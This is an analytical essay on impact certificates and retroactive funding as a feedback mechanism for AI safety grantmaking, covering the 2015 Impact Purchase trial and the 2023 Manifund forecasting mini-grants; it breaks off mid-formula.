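# Impact certificates and retroactive funding as feedback for AI safety work

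## How paying for results after the fact works

In retroactive funding, a funder pays for finished work based on a judgment of what it achieved. An impact certificate is a claim to the credit for a piece of work's good effects, and its owner can sell it whole or in shares. In an impact market, investors buy certificates early and hope to sell them later to a retroactive funder who values the result. Paul Christiano and Katja Grace ran the first trial of certificates in 2015. Ben Kuhn, who sold half the credit for a blog post in that trial, attributes the invention of certificates to them. Charitable funds and blockchain communities have since tried their own versions.

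The method interests people in AI safety, the field that works to keep advanced AI from doing catastrophic harm, because funders there have to choose projects in advance and seldom find out whether they chose well. 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* (2026), a guide for people considering the job, reports that donors gave the field about $9 million in 2017. In 2025 a single funder, Coefficient Giving, gave over $400 million, and it planned to spend more than $1 billion in 2026. According to the guide, grantmakers mostly rely on personal heuristics, gut feeling, conversations with colleagues and the outcomes of similar past grants, though those outcomes are only useful if somebody knows what they were.

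In global health, someone often checks afterwards what a grant achieved. *What We've Learned from Our First Lookbacks* (2025), by the charity evaluator GiveWell, compares what GiveWell expected from two old grants with what it later believed they had done. GiveWell had expected a $17 million grant for childhood vaccination in northern Nigeria to avert 4,300 deaths. It now estimates 7,900, because enrolling a child cost about $20 instead of $40. It lowered its estimate for a vitamin A programme from 2,200 deaths averted to 450, because deficiency turned out to be rarer than it had assumed and more children would have received the supplements anyway. The second of these reasons concerns counterfactual impact, the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the work or the money. All these numbers are modelled estimates, and GiveWell had to correct an error in them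 within two weeks of publishing, but the models used real costs and survey data.

AI safety has no outcome measure comparable to an infection rate. If a catastrophe doesn't happen, its absence doesn't show which grant prevented it, or whether any did. In *AI governance work needs much better monitoring* (2026), the donor adviser Jack Lewars reports a survey by the think tank Future Matters, which found that 13 of 22 major donors could not tell whether AI governance work achieves anything. The 13 included four of the six donors who worked at leading AI companies.

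Lewars thinks donors are responsible for much of this. They could agree on indicators with a grantee before sending the money, check whether a bill borrows the grantee's wording, or call congressional staff and ask who influenced them. He is probably right that these checks would separate active organisations from idle ones. As he concedes, they would not settle the harder question of whether the policies are good, and reasonable people disagree about some policies, such as slowing AI development. Wording in a statute is evidence of influence, but anyone who pays for results also has to judge whether the influence helped.

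### Judging instead of predicting

Retroactive funding is based on the premise that "it's easier to agree on what was useful in the past" than on what might be useful later (Optimism, *How Retro Funding Works*). Optimism is a blockchain network that pays software developers retroactively. Owocki (2026), in *Retroactive Funding*, credits the idea to Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the Ethereum blockchain, who set it out in 2021.

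Scott Alexander's *Impact Markets* (Astral Codex Ten, 2022), the fullest treatment of how such a market might run, explains the intuition. A conventional grantmaker must predict which projects will work, whereas a retroactive one only has to see which did. It is now obvious, for example, that penicillin worked and flying cars didn't. Kuhn compares retroactive funding to buying a shirt, where shoppers choose from finished shirts instead of paying a tailor in advance. This makes choosing easier and gives the tailor more reason to finish the shirt, since the tailor bears the loss if it never appears.

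The premise that success is easier to judge afterward than to predict is hard to fault, because a later judge can know everything an earlier one knew, plus what has happened since. But judging afterward can still be very hard, and penicillin is about as easy a case as anyone could choose. Alexander also gives a harder one, lobbying against future pandemics, where success means that a pandemic doesn't happen. Much AI safety work is more like the lobbying than like penicillin.

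### The three parties

Alexander's main example has a founder, an investor and a retro funder. The founder has a $1 million plan to end malaria in Senegal. If it works, it will bring benefits worth $5 million to the Senegalese. Ordinary foundations don't see its merit, so the founder takes it to venture capitalists with biotech experience, who like it and buy the whole certificate for $1 million. The founder spends that money on the project, and malaria disappears from Senegal.

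A retro funder (Alexander's term is "final oracular funder") is a person or body that judges finished work and pays for it. Once the country is free of malaria, a foundation values the benefit at $5 million and buys the certificate from the investors at that price. The investors, who put in $1 million, make a profit of $4 million. If the plan had failed, no foundation would have bought the certificate, and they would have lost their $1 million.

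Someone still has to predict the results, but that job moves from the foundation, which may know little epidemiology and has no easy way to poll the world's epidemiologists, to people who think they know the subject and will stake money on it. *Why impact certs might be really good*, a note in favour of the idea, describes this as separating the people who take risks from the people who buy impact. However, investors will pay for a certificate only if they have some confidence that someone will later buy it.

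Few people can put up $1 million alone, so Alexander would split the certificate into, say, 10,000 shares at $100 each. A $5 million purchase would then pay $500 per share. But if the project needs a $500,000 medicine factory and the founder sells only $400,000 of shares, the factory can't be built and the early buyers have wasted their money. He therefore favours an assurance contract, as used by the crowdfunding site Kickstarter, in which buyers pledge money and nobody pays until the pledges cover the whole cost.

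### When an investor should buy

Suppose a project costs *C*, a retro funder will pay *V* if it succeeds and nothing if it fails, and the chance of success is *p*. Leave aside how long the investor must wait, which lowers what any later payment is worth today. An investor who covers the full cost comes out ahead on average if

*p* × *V* > *C*.

Suppose a project costs $10,000, has a 20% chance of success and would earn a payment of $60,000 if it succeeds. The expected payment is 0.2 × $60,000 = $12,000, so the investor gains $2,000 on average and should buy. The break-even chance of success is $10,000 / $60,000, or one in six. If the payment matches what the project is worth, $12,000 is the project's ex ante value, which is its expected worth before the work begins. Its ex post value, which is what it turns out to be worth, is either $60,000 or nothing.

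The investor loses the entire stake four times out of five. Spreading the money over ten independent projects of this kind still leaves about a 38% chance of a loss, because the investor loses money if only one project succeeds or none do. A commenter on a later trial of the idea, who had discussed its design with Alexander, worried that investors seemed to be taking on extra risk without a premium.

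The rule also has no penalty for harm, since an investor loses no more on a project that ends in disaster than on one that achieves nothing.

*Retro funder profile and Manifund team recs ACX Grants 2024*, a guide to a certificate round on the charitable funding website Manifund, describes one way for a retro funder to set *V*. Retro funders were to take the grant they would have made in advance and divide it by the chance of success they would have given the project. If a fund would have given $20,000 to an AI safety conference with a 50% chance of going well, it pays $40,000 for the certificate once the conference has gone well.

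Under this formula, investors profit on average only if they correctly judge a project more likely to succeed than the funder did. If the funder would have granted the full cost *C* and put the chance of success at *q*, it later pays *C*/*q* if the project succeeds. An investor who believes the chance is *p* expects *p* × *C*/*q*, which exceeds *C* only if *p* is greater than *q*. In the example above, a funder that had put the chance at one in six would pay $60,000. An investor who agrees with that estimate expects no profit, while one who correctly puts the chance at one in five makes the $2,000 on average.

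Other pricing rules lack this property. A commenter on the *Retro funder profile and Manifund team recs ACX Grants 2024* post imagined a project that needs $1 and will predictably produce $10 of value. A normal grantmaker pays the $1 and keeps the $9 surplus. If a retro funder pays for the full value, the surplus goes to whichever investor bought in first. Dividing the cost by the chance of success avoids this, because a project certain to succeed would earn back only its cost. Giving the funder first pick also avoids it, as in Alexander's 2024 round, where only the proposals the funder passed over went to market. But the commenters noticed that Manifund's own explanation, *Impact certificates*, used an example in which the buyer pays for the full impact, so the two documents gave different rules for setting the price.

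Economists who study payment for innovation find a similar trade-off. Sayed and Snyder show that a contract that pays for success attracts firms that are more likely to succeed, but also lets them earn more profit than they need.

Paying for results after the fact can benefit both the funder and the investor. Alexander supposes that a foundation funds malaria projects that cost $1 million each, and that one in four succeeds, so each success costs it $4 million on average. An investor who picks successful projects half the time spends an average of $2 million per success. Both gain if the foundation buys a success from the investor for any price between $2 million and $4 million. If the investor is no better than the foundation at picking projects, no price benefits both.

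### Three signals

AI safety work gets little feedback, so what people could learn from trading certificates matters more than the trading itself. They could learn from three things, each of which can go wrong in its own way.

The starting price is a forecast of both whether the project will succeed and how much a buyer will pay if it does. In an example on Manifund's page, an investor called Ivan pays $3,000 for half of a project to build a pandemic forecasting model, which values the whole project at $6,000. The model proves useful, and a foundation values the project at $18,000 and buys Ivan's half for $9,000. If every bidder had expected the project to be worth $18,000 on success and nothing otherwise, the $6,000 valuation would imply that they put the chance of success at one in three. But an outsider who sees only the $6,000 can't distinguish this from a two-in-three chance that the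 whole project would sell for $9,000.

Researchers learn from the final payment what an informed judge thought of their work, and this is the signal most likely to change what they do next. But it is only one judge's opinion, and Alexander points out that the amount might depend on which grantmaker evaluates the project, or on that person's mood. A number without reasons would teach a researcher little. Manifund's *ACX Grants 2 Pitch to Retro Funders* therefore urges buyers to write down in advance how they intend to value projects, with examples of grants they have made and the amounts.

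Finally, an investor's record can show how good their judgment is. Alexander suspects that some ordinary donors, such as "random Google engineers", have a hidden talent for picking charities, and a market would help identify them. A funder could then hire them or give them a budget. But this takes many bets. An investor who makes ten picks, each with a 20% chance of success, will see two or more succeed about 62% of the time. If each pick has only a 10% chance, that will still happen 26% of the time, so ten bets are far too few to distinguish the two investors. A good record also shows only that an investor can predict the retro funder's verdicts, so if those verdicts are wrong, the investors with the best records will be those who best predict the funder's mistakes.

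### What a designer has to settle

Most of Alexander's post discusses practical choices, several of which he leaves undecided. The biggest is who buys the certificates at the end. A fixed pot of money is simple to announce, but investors then compete for it. Investors who put in $1 million against a $1 million pot break even on average, but if others later add $9 million, the average return falls to ten cents on the dollar. A cap on investment would prevent that but leave good projects short of money. A very large foundation could instead promise to buy every certificate that meets its standard. Each investor would then depend on one institution's preferences, and a new director with other priorities could make a good project's certificates worthless. Many independent buyers would be best. Alexander doubts that effective altruism (a movement to find the most effective ways of doing good,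 to which many of these funders belong) could supply them, because its funders think so alike that their prices would feel collusive.

The buyer also needs a way to set the price. "We will pay $1000 for every life saved" is clear, but it suits only work with countable results, and it encourages founders to do the least that still counts. Ordinary grantmaking judgment can be applied to any work, but it leaves investors guessing how much the buyer will pay. Alexander suggests a middle course, a loose schedule in which a funder might offer $500,000 for an important insight into AI alignment, comparable to certain named earlier ones, and $100,000 for a minor but useful one. This looks like the most workable of the three for AI safety, if people can agree on which past insights were important.

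If founders can keep shares, one who sells half the malaria certificate for the $1 million collects $2.5 million for the other half when the foundation buys it. That would draw talented people into charity, but money meant for the sick may end up paying for founders' luxuries. Alexander reports a reviewer's example of an AI safety researcher who earns an ordinary engineer's six-figure salary but whom the big foundations might consider worth $10 million a year. If the market succeeded, they might have to pay something like that for the same research.

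If a scientist who cured malaria sells the whole certificate, then in theory the buyer can claim credit for the cure and the scientist no longer can. Few people would accept this, so Alexander considers selling only the credit for funding the work. In Kuhn's more practical view, the buyer is really paying to encourage the seller to do more such work, and recording the sale is meant to stop anyone from selling more than 100% of the same impact.

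Prices at the start can be fixed or set by bidders. If a founder honestly asks for $1 million for a project that everyone knows is worth $5 million, the first people to see the offer can buy shares at $100 and resell them at $499, profiting only because they acted first. Manifund used an auction. Suppose a project needs $5,000 and receives four bids: $1,000 at a $10,000 valuation, $3,000 at $8,000, $2,000 at $6,000 and $3,000 at $5,000. The site accepts bids from the highest valuation down until the shares run out, and everyone pays the lowest accepted price. The first three bidders therefore buy the whole project for $6,000. Alexander also sketches an auction in which the sum is fixed and investors compete to accept a smaller share. A winner who pays $1 million for 21% of the malaria project would receive $1.05 million at the end, a fair profit that leaves most of the surplus with the funder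 and the people it serves.

Another question is whether investors may keep their profits. The lawyer Alexander consulted regarded certificates as unregistered securities, which Americans may sell to accredited investors, roughly those who earn more than $200,000 a year. He also said that buying one would never be tax-deductible. The 2024 Manifund round avoided private profit by paying in charitable dollars, which the holder may direct to charity but not withdraw for private use. Someone who puts $100 into a project that doubles in value gets $200 to give away. This removes most of the appeal to venture capitalists and leaves donors who want more say over where charitable money goes.

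### Prizes, bonds and purchase commitments

Paying for results is much older than impact certificates. The Market Shaping Accelerator (2023), a University of Chicago programme, distinguishes push funding, such as a research grant, which pays for inputs, from pull funding, which pays for outputs and outcomes. An ordinary prize is pull funding, but it goes to whoever did the work, and they have to find money for the attempt elsewhere. In a social impact bond, as Effective Altruism Concepts defines it, investors pay for a service up front and a government or donor repays them with a premium that depends on the results. An advance market commitment is a promise to buy a successful innovation at a price set in advance (Founders Pledge, *UChicago's Market Shaping Accelerator*). In an impact market, investors provide push funding and retro funders provide pull funding. Unlike the bond and the commitment,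 it lets investors trade their shares and doesn't require anyone to define success beforehand. This suits research, where the most useful result may be one that no funder thought to ask for, but investors have to guess what a future judge will value.

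## The 2015 impact purchase

Certificates began as a proposal for a whole system of charitable funding in Christiano's *Certificates of impact* (2014). A few months later, Christiano and Grace (2015) announced a trial called the Impact Purchase. They planned to spend $10,000 over the year, in ten rounds of $1,000, on finished projects with "a significant long-term humanitarian impact", and to buy less than half of the credit for any one project. Christiano and Grace acted as the retro funders, and there were no outside investors. The sellers had done the work without any promise of payment.

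### The argument for certificates

Like later advocates of retroactive funding, Christiano started from the difficulty of predicting how projects will turn out. He thought such predictions were often beyond small donors and hardest for new kinds of project. He and Grace returned to the subject in *Projections vs. Evaluations* (2015), an essay for the trial's website. Christiano cared most about using certificates to fund research. A research group could employ people in exchange for a share of their certificates and sell these to funding agencies. The group, rather than the agencies, would then have to predict what the research would produce, and it would have to find the money for salaries until the sale.

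In his system, owning the certificate for a deed counts as having done it. A funder who would spend $100 to make a deed happen should therefore pay up to $100 for its certificate once somebody else has done it. Only the people who did the work can issue the certificate, and each deed can have only one.

Christiano argued that the price would then settle at the cost of producing the impact. Suppose certificates for a kind of result sell for $100. Anyone who can produce the result for $80 will do so and sell the certificate, and anyone who would have to spend $120 will buy a certificate instead. Production grows until the next result costs $100, and donors keep buying until another result is worth only $100 to them, so the price equals both the marginal cost and what the marginal donor is willing to pay.

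This works only if sellers treat a sale as giving something up. Someone who will still count a finished project as their own good deed after selling the certificate might accept a dollar for it, and the price could fall far below what the work cost or was worth. Christiano and Grace therefore asked sellers to accept an offer only if they would be willing to undo the project's good effects for that sum.

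Christiano also noted that some of the money would go to people who would have done the work anyway, because cheap results sell at the same price as expensive ones. In his example, research in high-energy physics produces some cosmology almost unavoidably, so cosmology funders who bought the physicists' certificates would get nothing for the money. He expected this problem to be worst for the first funders to adopt the system, but guessed that it mattered less than the good projects nobody was doing. His own trial had the same problem, because its largest known purchase rewarded work done in 2013, which a fund announced in 2015 can't have caused.

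### The auction

Sellers briefly described their project and named an asking price, the lowest amount they would accept to undo it. Christiano and Grace estimated each project's impact and bought where they got the most impact per dollar. Kuhn explained that his asking price affected whether he sold, but not how much he received.

That rule is meant to make stating their true minimum price the best choice for sellers. Suppose the auction would pay $600 for half of a blog post and the author's true minimum is $400. Asking for $500 would still bring $600, and asking for $700 would lose the sale. Asking for $300 would also bring $600, but if the auction price turned out to be $350, the author would sell below their minimum.

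By December they had spent $5,000, and they dropped the auction for the final round, in which they planned to spend the other $5,000. Sellers now had to submit only a one-sentence description and a price, with an optional link, and the two sides could haggle. Christiano and Grace had found that rewarding truthful prices made the process much more burdensome for everyone, and had realised that the incentives would never be very good with repeated rounds and more than one buyer. A seller who expects another buyer next month has a reason to hold out for more, and Kuhn had given this as his reason for naming a price above zero.

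### What the money bought

The first round drew eight submissions, according to The Impact Purchase's *Impact purchase first round results* (2015). Christiano and Grace bought half of Kuhn's review of the evidence on donation matching, in which a large donor promises to match other people's gifts. They also bought 3% of Oliver Habryka's work organising parties to mark the end of *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a work of fan fiction popular among effective altruists. The second round had twelve submissions and one purchase, a share in the founding of EA Melbourne, a local effective altruism group. In the third round, Owen Cotton-Barratt and a forum user called Larks joined Christiano and Grace in buying certificates.

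| Round | Buyer | Share | Price | Valuation of the whole |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Christiano and Grace | 50% of Kuhn's review | $600 | $1,200 |
| 1 | Christiano and Grace | 3% of Habryka's party organising | $400 | about $13,300 |
| 2 | Christiano and Grace | 1/70 of EA Melbourne's founding | $1,000 | $70,000 |
| 3 | Christiano and Grace | another 1/70 of EA Melbourne's founding | $1,700 | $119,000 |
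| 3 | Cotton-Barratt | 0.4% of EA Melbourne's founding | $200 | $50,000 |
| 3 | Cotton-Barratt | a third of Kuhn's review, resold by Christiano and Grace | $400 | $1,200 |
| 3 | Larks | 9.9% of Habryka's party organising, partly resold | $1,000 | about $10,100 |

Christiano and Grace concluded from the first price that, if the system was working, about $1,200 would buy an investigation as good as Kuhn's, and anyone who could produce one could expect to be paid that much. People often write such posts for less than their time is worth because they want the posts to exist, but Christiano and Grace meant the $1,200 as a full price, since a seller who gives up the credit should charge for that too.

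One sale in a market with one pair of buyers is weak evidence of a going rate. Cotton-Barratt later paid the same price, but he already knew what the first buyers had paid. The prices for EA Melbourne are more informative. Christiano and Grace valued its founding at $70,000 in donations, yet they paid 70% more for their second share than for a first share of the same size, which raised the implied value of the whole to $119,000. They had an extra $700 to spend from reselling old certificates. In the same round, Cotton-Barratt bought at a price that valued the whole at $50,000. An outsider who saw the price rise might have concluded that the group had turned out better than expected, but the likelier cause was a bigger budget.

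None of the purchases in these three rounds was AI research. The nearest candidate was a chapter of João Fabiano's doctoral thesis on moral enhancement and the complexity of human values, which matters for giving an AI good goals. Christiano and Grace were so unsure and sceptical of its content that they didn't evaluate it in detail. Larks thought it had "quite high value". He estimated how long the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, would take to produce something similar, how that would compare with its usual output, and what its researchers cost. Because the chapter was already written, the three didn't have to predict whether the project would succeed, but they still disagreed about whether the work was any good.

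The trial had one indirect link to AI. Ryan Carey, who founded EA Melbourne with Brayden McLean, said the money would help him study machine learning.

### Rough evaluations

Christiano and Grace measured most projects in "stimulated" donations, the extra money they thought a project would lead effective altruists to give. For Kuhn's review, they estimated that effective altruists and related groups moved about $500,000 a year through donation matching. They also estimated that fully understanding matching might improve the results by $6,000 a year, that the review provided perhaps one thirtieth of that understanding, and that its effects would last three years. This gives $6,000 × 3 / 30 = $600. They later thought three years was too short. They did not explain how they chose one thirtieth, and using one fifteenth would have doubled the result.

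They stressed that only the ratios between projects mattered, so an error that affected every estimate equally would do no harm. But the estimates had different inputs. For the parties, they multiplied 1,300 guests by $15 each and gave Habryka a quarter of the credit, which came to $4,875. An error in the $15 would change the estimate for the parties but not the one for Kuhn's review.

The choice of unit also affected whether the purchases looked like good value. Kuhn reported that the buyers, by their own estimates, had paid almost double what the same impact would have cost through GiveWell's top charities. That holds if a dollar of stimulated donations is worth the same as a dollar given to those charities. In the next round, Christiano and Grace said they placed a value several times lower on gifts to the charities, which would make the first purchases a bargain.

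They also tried the method on a 90-minute computing lesson for 25 small children. They imagined about two million such lessons, enough to reach a year's cohort of American children, and guessed that together these would do a hundred-thousandth as much good as a $1 trillion grant to science. That put the value of the one lesson at $5. They themselves called this evaluation ridiculous. They used a better method for a blog post on job hunting, asking a handful of readers whether it had helped.

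The founders of the Impact Purchase found it hard to evaluate projects quickly enough to justify the effort when so little money was at stake. They expected this to improve with practice and with earlier prices to compare against. A shopper can judge a bottle of ketchup by comparing it with other bottles, but would struggle to work out its value from first principles. Such comparisons are a good reason to expect evaluations of blog posts and local groups to improve, but they help less with research whose main value lies in being unlike anything before it.

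Dividing the credit was just as hard. The rules excluded joint projects unless the participants had agreed on their shares, but almost every project depended on other people's work. Christiano and Grace declined to evaluate Kuhn's teaching at a summer programme, partly because Christiano was involved in it. They also set aside a project to get papers translated, because they couldn't separate its value from that of the translation itself. They gave EA Melbourne's formal group 10% of the credit for the city's effective altruists, after a few conversations that left them with "a vague intuitive feeling". AI safety papers usually have several authors and build on other groups' ideas, so a buyer of safety research would often face this problem.

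Two of their other policies would have counted against safety research. They mostly held off buying impacts that had not yet materialised, such as a change of mind in someone who had yet to act on it. They also paid for what a project had achieved, regardless of how good a bet it had been, so a sensible research project that found nothing would have been worth nothing to them. When someone asked whether a donated lottery ticket that cost $1 and had an expected value of $2 could still be sold for $2 after losing, Christiano replied that it was worth nothing after the drawing.

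Few people took part. In December Christiano said that without new publicity the buyers weren't getting many new applicants each month. Sellers who failed in the first round learned little, because the buyers had no time to write up those evaluations. From the third round, the buyers opened a public comment thread for each project whose owner agreed and explained their decisions there, including decisions not to buy. Sellers probably learned more from these explanations than from the prices, and the buyers could have written them without using certificates.

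### Can a seller give up a good deed?

After his sale, Kuhn told readers to consider his review "only 50% as much of a good deed" as before. Taken literally, this is false, because the review helped the same people after the sale and he was still its author. He admitted that others might still give him nearly all the social credit.

When a commenter on Christiano's proposal asked why anyone should care about owning certificates, Christiano described them as a way of accounting for causal responsibility. He argued that the results would be good if people followed the system. The system is therefore a convention, much like the rule that a sold car no longer belongs to the seller, and it depends on other people following it.

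Another commenter gave an example of what happens when one side doesn't. A donor with $100 to give thinks a foundation wastes its money on certificates. She gives $150 to a charity, taking the extra $50 from her savings, and sells the whole certificate to the foundation for $50. The foundation believes that its $50 has produced a $150 donation. But she would have given $100 anyway, so the foundation has added only $50, a third of what its accounts show, even though those accounts are correct under the rules.

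The same commenter imagined two donors who each later regret their choice of charity and swap certificates, so that each owns the credit for the other's gift. Someone else in the thread had suggested comparing two people's strategies by seeing who ended up with more certificates, but after a swap, people can no longer tell from the holdings whose judgment was better. They could tell from a record of every transaction, as long as they looked at the history as well as the current owner.

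Kuhn doubted that the convention would last. He wrote that if the programme ended and no other buyers appeared, nobody would much care who owned half of his post, and the payment would be close to free money. By 2020 the trial's website was inactive.

### What a certificate is worth later

Other objections in the threads concerned resale. One commenter asked what would anchor the price of a certificate, as future profits anchor the price of a company's stock, and doubted that anyone would want a certificate for something done 80 years earlier. Christiano answered that the anchor is a funder who buys certificates to keep them. If the US National Science Foundation bought research results in this way, other people would buy certificates expecting to sell them to it. A funder left holding an old certificate is no worse off than one who made a grant, since a grant can't be resold either.

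That is a fair answer for the final buyer, but not for anyone who bought hoping to resell. If the value of a piece of AI safety research takes twenty years to become clear, its early backers need a funder who still cares about the question by then and still honours the certificate. Another critic compared certificates to carbon credits, whose holders had rushed to sell when they lost confidence in what the credits represented. Christiano thought buyers could allow for this risk in the price. He conceded that the system offers no protection against people doing harm, and left that to the law.

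### Interest from AI safety

Some people in AI safety liked the idea mostly for its convenience, not for its use of markets. Ben Hoffman had done trial work for AI Impacts, Grace's research group on the future of AI, and found it cumbersome to agree on tasks in advance and check in whenever the plan changed. He asked whether the group might pay for his research after he finished it. Grace said this sounded much better in principle, largely because it would take less of her time to manage.

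In *The Case for Impact Purchase* (2020), Linda Linsefors argued for reviving the scheme alongside ordinary grants. She organised AI safety events and usually started work within weeks of having an idea, while a grant took months. Funders had turned her down because she had no budget, because she asked for less than the minimum, and because her project had ties to a hostel for effective altruists that they were undecided about. None of them had evaluated the project itself, so she learned almost nothing about her work from the refusals. She wanted to know whether anyone would pay for it once they had seen it.

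Eleven days later, after discussing the post with commenters, she had largely changed her mind. She now thought that living from one sale to the next would resemble the pressure on academics to publish constantly. She also thought that the projects with the highest potential impact are often very risky and will mostly achieve little, so a researcher who depended on selling results would do better to avoid them. Investors could in theory take on that risk, but she doubted that they would appear, and she saw little difference for the researcher between asking an investor for money and applying for a grant.

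## The 2023 forecasting mini-grants market

In the 2015 trial, the sellers had already finished their work, so nobody had to bet on it in advance. In 2023, Scott Alexander ran a small market that included investors. He worked with the team behind Manifold, a website where people bet play money on future events, and the team built Manifund to handle the trading. Every project had to concern forecasting, which Alexander chose as an easy, contained field for a first test. Investors backed 18 projects, including a podcast and a study of long-run forecasts.

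### The rules

Alexander set out the terms in *Announcing Forecasting Impact Mini-Grants* (2023). Founders could ask for up to $20,000 and could sell all or part of the certificate. Only accredited investors could bid in the auctions, which closed in March. Alexander said he would count only the work founders had completed by 1 September.

Alexander planned to spend three times what the investors had put in, up to a limit of $20,000, and to divide the money in proportion to the projects' judged value. If three projects were worth $70,000, $20,000 and $10,000, their owners would receive $14,000, $4,000 and $2,000. An anonymous donor then offered another $20,000. Alexander told Astral Codex Ten readers that he would accept it only if he found enough good projects, so investors were bidding for a pot of between $20,000 and $40,000.

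In September, five judges, including Alexander and Manifold co-founder Austin Chen, put a dollar value on each project. Alexander offered to buy the certificates at the median value. This made the payments more informative than under his first plan, because each was based on what the middle judge thought the project was worth and didn't depend on how good the other projects were. But Alexander didn't choose the judges until September, so investors bid without knowing whose opinion they were trying to predict.

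### What investors got back

Investors spent $33,220. At the median values, only one of the 18 projects made them a profit, according to Alexander's results post on Astral Codex Ten. He and Chen then raised their offers for two projects they especially liked, which brought the number of profitable projects to three. Alexander estimated the total value produced at $21,125 to $31,125. The organisers paid out about $31,000, so the $10,000 difference between his low and high estimates is probably the amount they added for those two projects.

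| Project | Investors paid | Final valuation of the whole | Offer for the investors' shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Maryland course | $300 | $7,500 | $7,500 |
| OPTIC, a student forecasting tournament | $3,901 | $9,200 (raised) | about $7,200 |
| Manifolio, a betting calculator | $4,000 | $9,200 (raised) | $6,900 |
| Subsidy for Polymarket | $8,000 | $600 | $600 or less |
| Devansh Mehta's impact assessment project | $3,000 | $1,000 | about $500 |
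| The Base Rate Times | nothing | $6,000 | none |

Investors paid $33,220 for only part of the shares, because some founders kept a stake. At those prices, all 18 projects together were worth about $45,000. Certificates priced at a dollar therefore sold for about 69 cents on average, or 47 cents without the raised offers. Investors could have predicted some of this loss, since $45,000 was more than the largest possible pot.

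Several investors didn't mind making no profit. In the comments on Astral Codex Ten, one whose $2,000 had shrunk to $1,489 rated the trial nine out of ten and said he had thought of the money as charity. Domenic Denicola, who held most of the investors' shares in OPTIC, said he would have been content to make nothing. This makes the starting prices harder to read as forecasts, because investors who are partly donating pay more than they expect to get back.

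### What six months revealed

Max Morawski wanted to teach a course on rationality and effective altruism at the University of Maryland, and he sold his whole certificate to Benjamin Cosman for $300. He expected about ten students and got about 60. The judges' median valuation was $7,500, so Cosman received 25 times what he had paid. Morawski reported on the course's Manifund page that he had spent about $1,000, most of it his own money. He earned nothing from the second sale because he had kept no shares, and Alexander invited him to get in touch about recovering his other expenses.

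Alexander showed how one might value the course. In his example, Morawski teaches 60 students a year for three years, and 5% of the 180, or nine people, become committed effective altruists or rationalists. Half of them might have joined anyway, which leaves about four. One might pledge a tenth of their lifetime income to charity and another might take up useful work, each producing perhaps $100,000 of charitable value. That totals $200,000, though Alexander suggested $100,000 for the course. He then reduced that figure steeply, partly because such reasoning makes recruitment look better than every other kind of grant, and partly because the course had little to do with forecasting. Most of the judges chose a figure between $5,000 and $10,000. One dissented, suspecting that the others had recognised the kind of project a large effective altruist funder would pay for.

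Attendance was the only observed number in this calculation. A commenter objected that the rest was made up, and that checking it would mean tracking the students for decades. Alexander replied that every grantmaker has this problem, and that he at least knew students had come. He was right, but that was all he had learned in the six months, and he still had to guess what the students would do with their lives.

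The judges had more evidence about OPTIC. Its three founders held a pilot tournament in April with 31 competitors. Denicola had paid $3,306 for his shares and stood to receive $6,072. The founders' *ACX Forecasting Mini-Grants Update* shows that the Long-Term Future Fund, a conventional grantmaker, had provided $2,100 of their $6,001 in funding. The fund held no shares, so the investors and one founder collected the whole payment for a result that a grant had helped to produce. Alexander also praised the founders' promise, noting that one of them later led the organising of a forecasting conference with more than 200 attendees. Their promise is a good reason to back them again, but it was not a result of the tournament.

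Investors put the most money into a project the judges hadn't wanted. Ezra Brodey's *Subsidize Real Money Prediction Markets on High Impact Topics* proposed spending $8,000 to encourage trading on Polymarket, a real-money prediction market. Alexander said the project had worked as planned, but he couldn't see what it added to the many markets Polymarket already ran. The project's final valuation was $600. Chen pointed out that a member of the founder's family had supplied 93% of the $8,000, which he thought was closer to a founder keeping shares than to an outsider choosing the project. If so, the largest investment in the round is very weak evidence about whether investors can pick projects.

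One commenter suggested that funders could prevent such waste by writing a paragraph about each proposal before the bidding. Alexander answered that he had received 500 proposals in an earlier grants round, and that writing about all of them would take longer than judging them in the usual way. He hoped a larger market would have many buyers whose tastes investors already knew. His answer makes sense for a large market, but he could have written a paragraph about each of the 18 projects funded in this one.

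Marcel van Diemen proposed the Base Rate Times, a news site built around prediction market forecasts, under the title *Like The Economist meets Metaculus*. He asked for $20,000, as much as the whole guaranteed pot, and nobody invested. He launched the site anyway, and the judges valued it at $6,000, but he received nothing from the round because only projects with investors qualified. Alexander counted this against the market, since van Diemen could have asked for an ordinary grant to cover his costs. The investor who rated the trial so highly blamed van Diemen's asking price and argued that he would have received the $6,000 at the end in an open market. Investors were right to refuse at $20,000, but the organisers could easily have let unfunded projects compete for the final payment. Chen said he would allow this in future rounds.

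Waiting changed at least one judge's mind. In *Austin's Scores*, Chen recalled that at first OPTIC had looked promising to him, Manifolio had seemed too geeky to succeed, and the Base Rate Times had looked like a scam. By September he thought these three accounted for almost all the value in the round. As a conventional grantmaker, he might well have turned down two of his three favourites. This is one person's memory of his first impressions, and he was hardly neutral about Manifolio, since he had invested in it and it calculates how much to bet on Manifold, his own company's site.

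Chen mostly checked whether people had delivered what they promised, though he had expected to spend his time weighing the value of a blog post against that of a software tool. Some people hadn't delivered. The founder of a project on forecasting with large language models admitted that he had released none of the promised code, models, data or paper, yet Manifund lists the project at $250.

Chen also thought his dollar figures could be off by a factor of two, and felt that the money and time spent on a project influenced him more than its results did. If other judges were influenced in the same way, the final price partly reflected the starting price, and the founder learned less from it than it seemed. According to a comment on the results, the average correlation between judges was about 0.4. At that level, one judge's scores are a poor guide to another's, but averaging five judges' scores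 makes them much more reliable. By the standard formula, the averages from two such panels would have a correlation of about 0.77. Two panels drawn from the same community could still agree and both be wrong.

### Devansh Mehta's unfinished project

In *Verifying and Quantifying the Outcomes of Nonprofits*, Mehta proposed to calculate the costs and benefits of three nonprofits in Auroville, a commune in southern India. Carl Saldanha became his main investor. By September Mehta was instead building a marketplace where readers could buy impact certificates for the results of Indian citizen journalism, such as recovering labourers' unpaid wages. He had design mock-ups and code for turning newsrooms' records into certificates, but no working prototype or sales.

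He said ordinary funders would be "aghast" at how far he had moved from his proposal. A retroactive funder has no reason to care, because it pays for whatever turns out to be useful.

Four of the five judges recommended fairly low sums. Marcus Abramovitch, who became a judge because he was Manifold's top-ranked forecaster, recommended $50,000, more than twice what the others assigned to all 18 projects combined. The median recommendation was $1,000.

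Abramovitch said he saw a 5% to 10% chance of the project being worth more than $1 million. Chen called $50,000 for mock-ups and some code "crazy". Someone else replied to Abramovitch that a guaranteed $50,000 seemed ludicrous but a 5% chance of $1 million seemed fairly reasonable, though both have the same expected value. The same person pointed out that Abramovitch was judging future impact, which retroactive funding was supposed to avoid.

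The disagreement is easier to see if the value of a project on the day of judging is written as

*R* + *p* × *S*,

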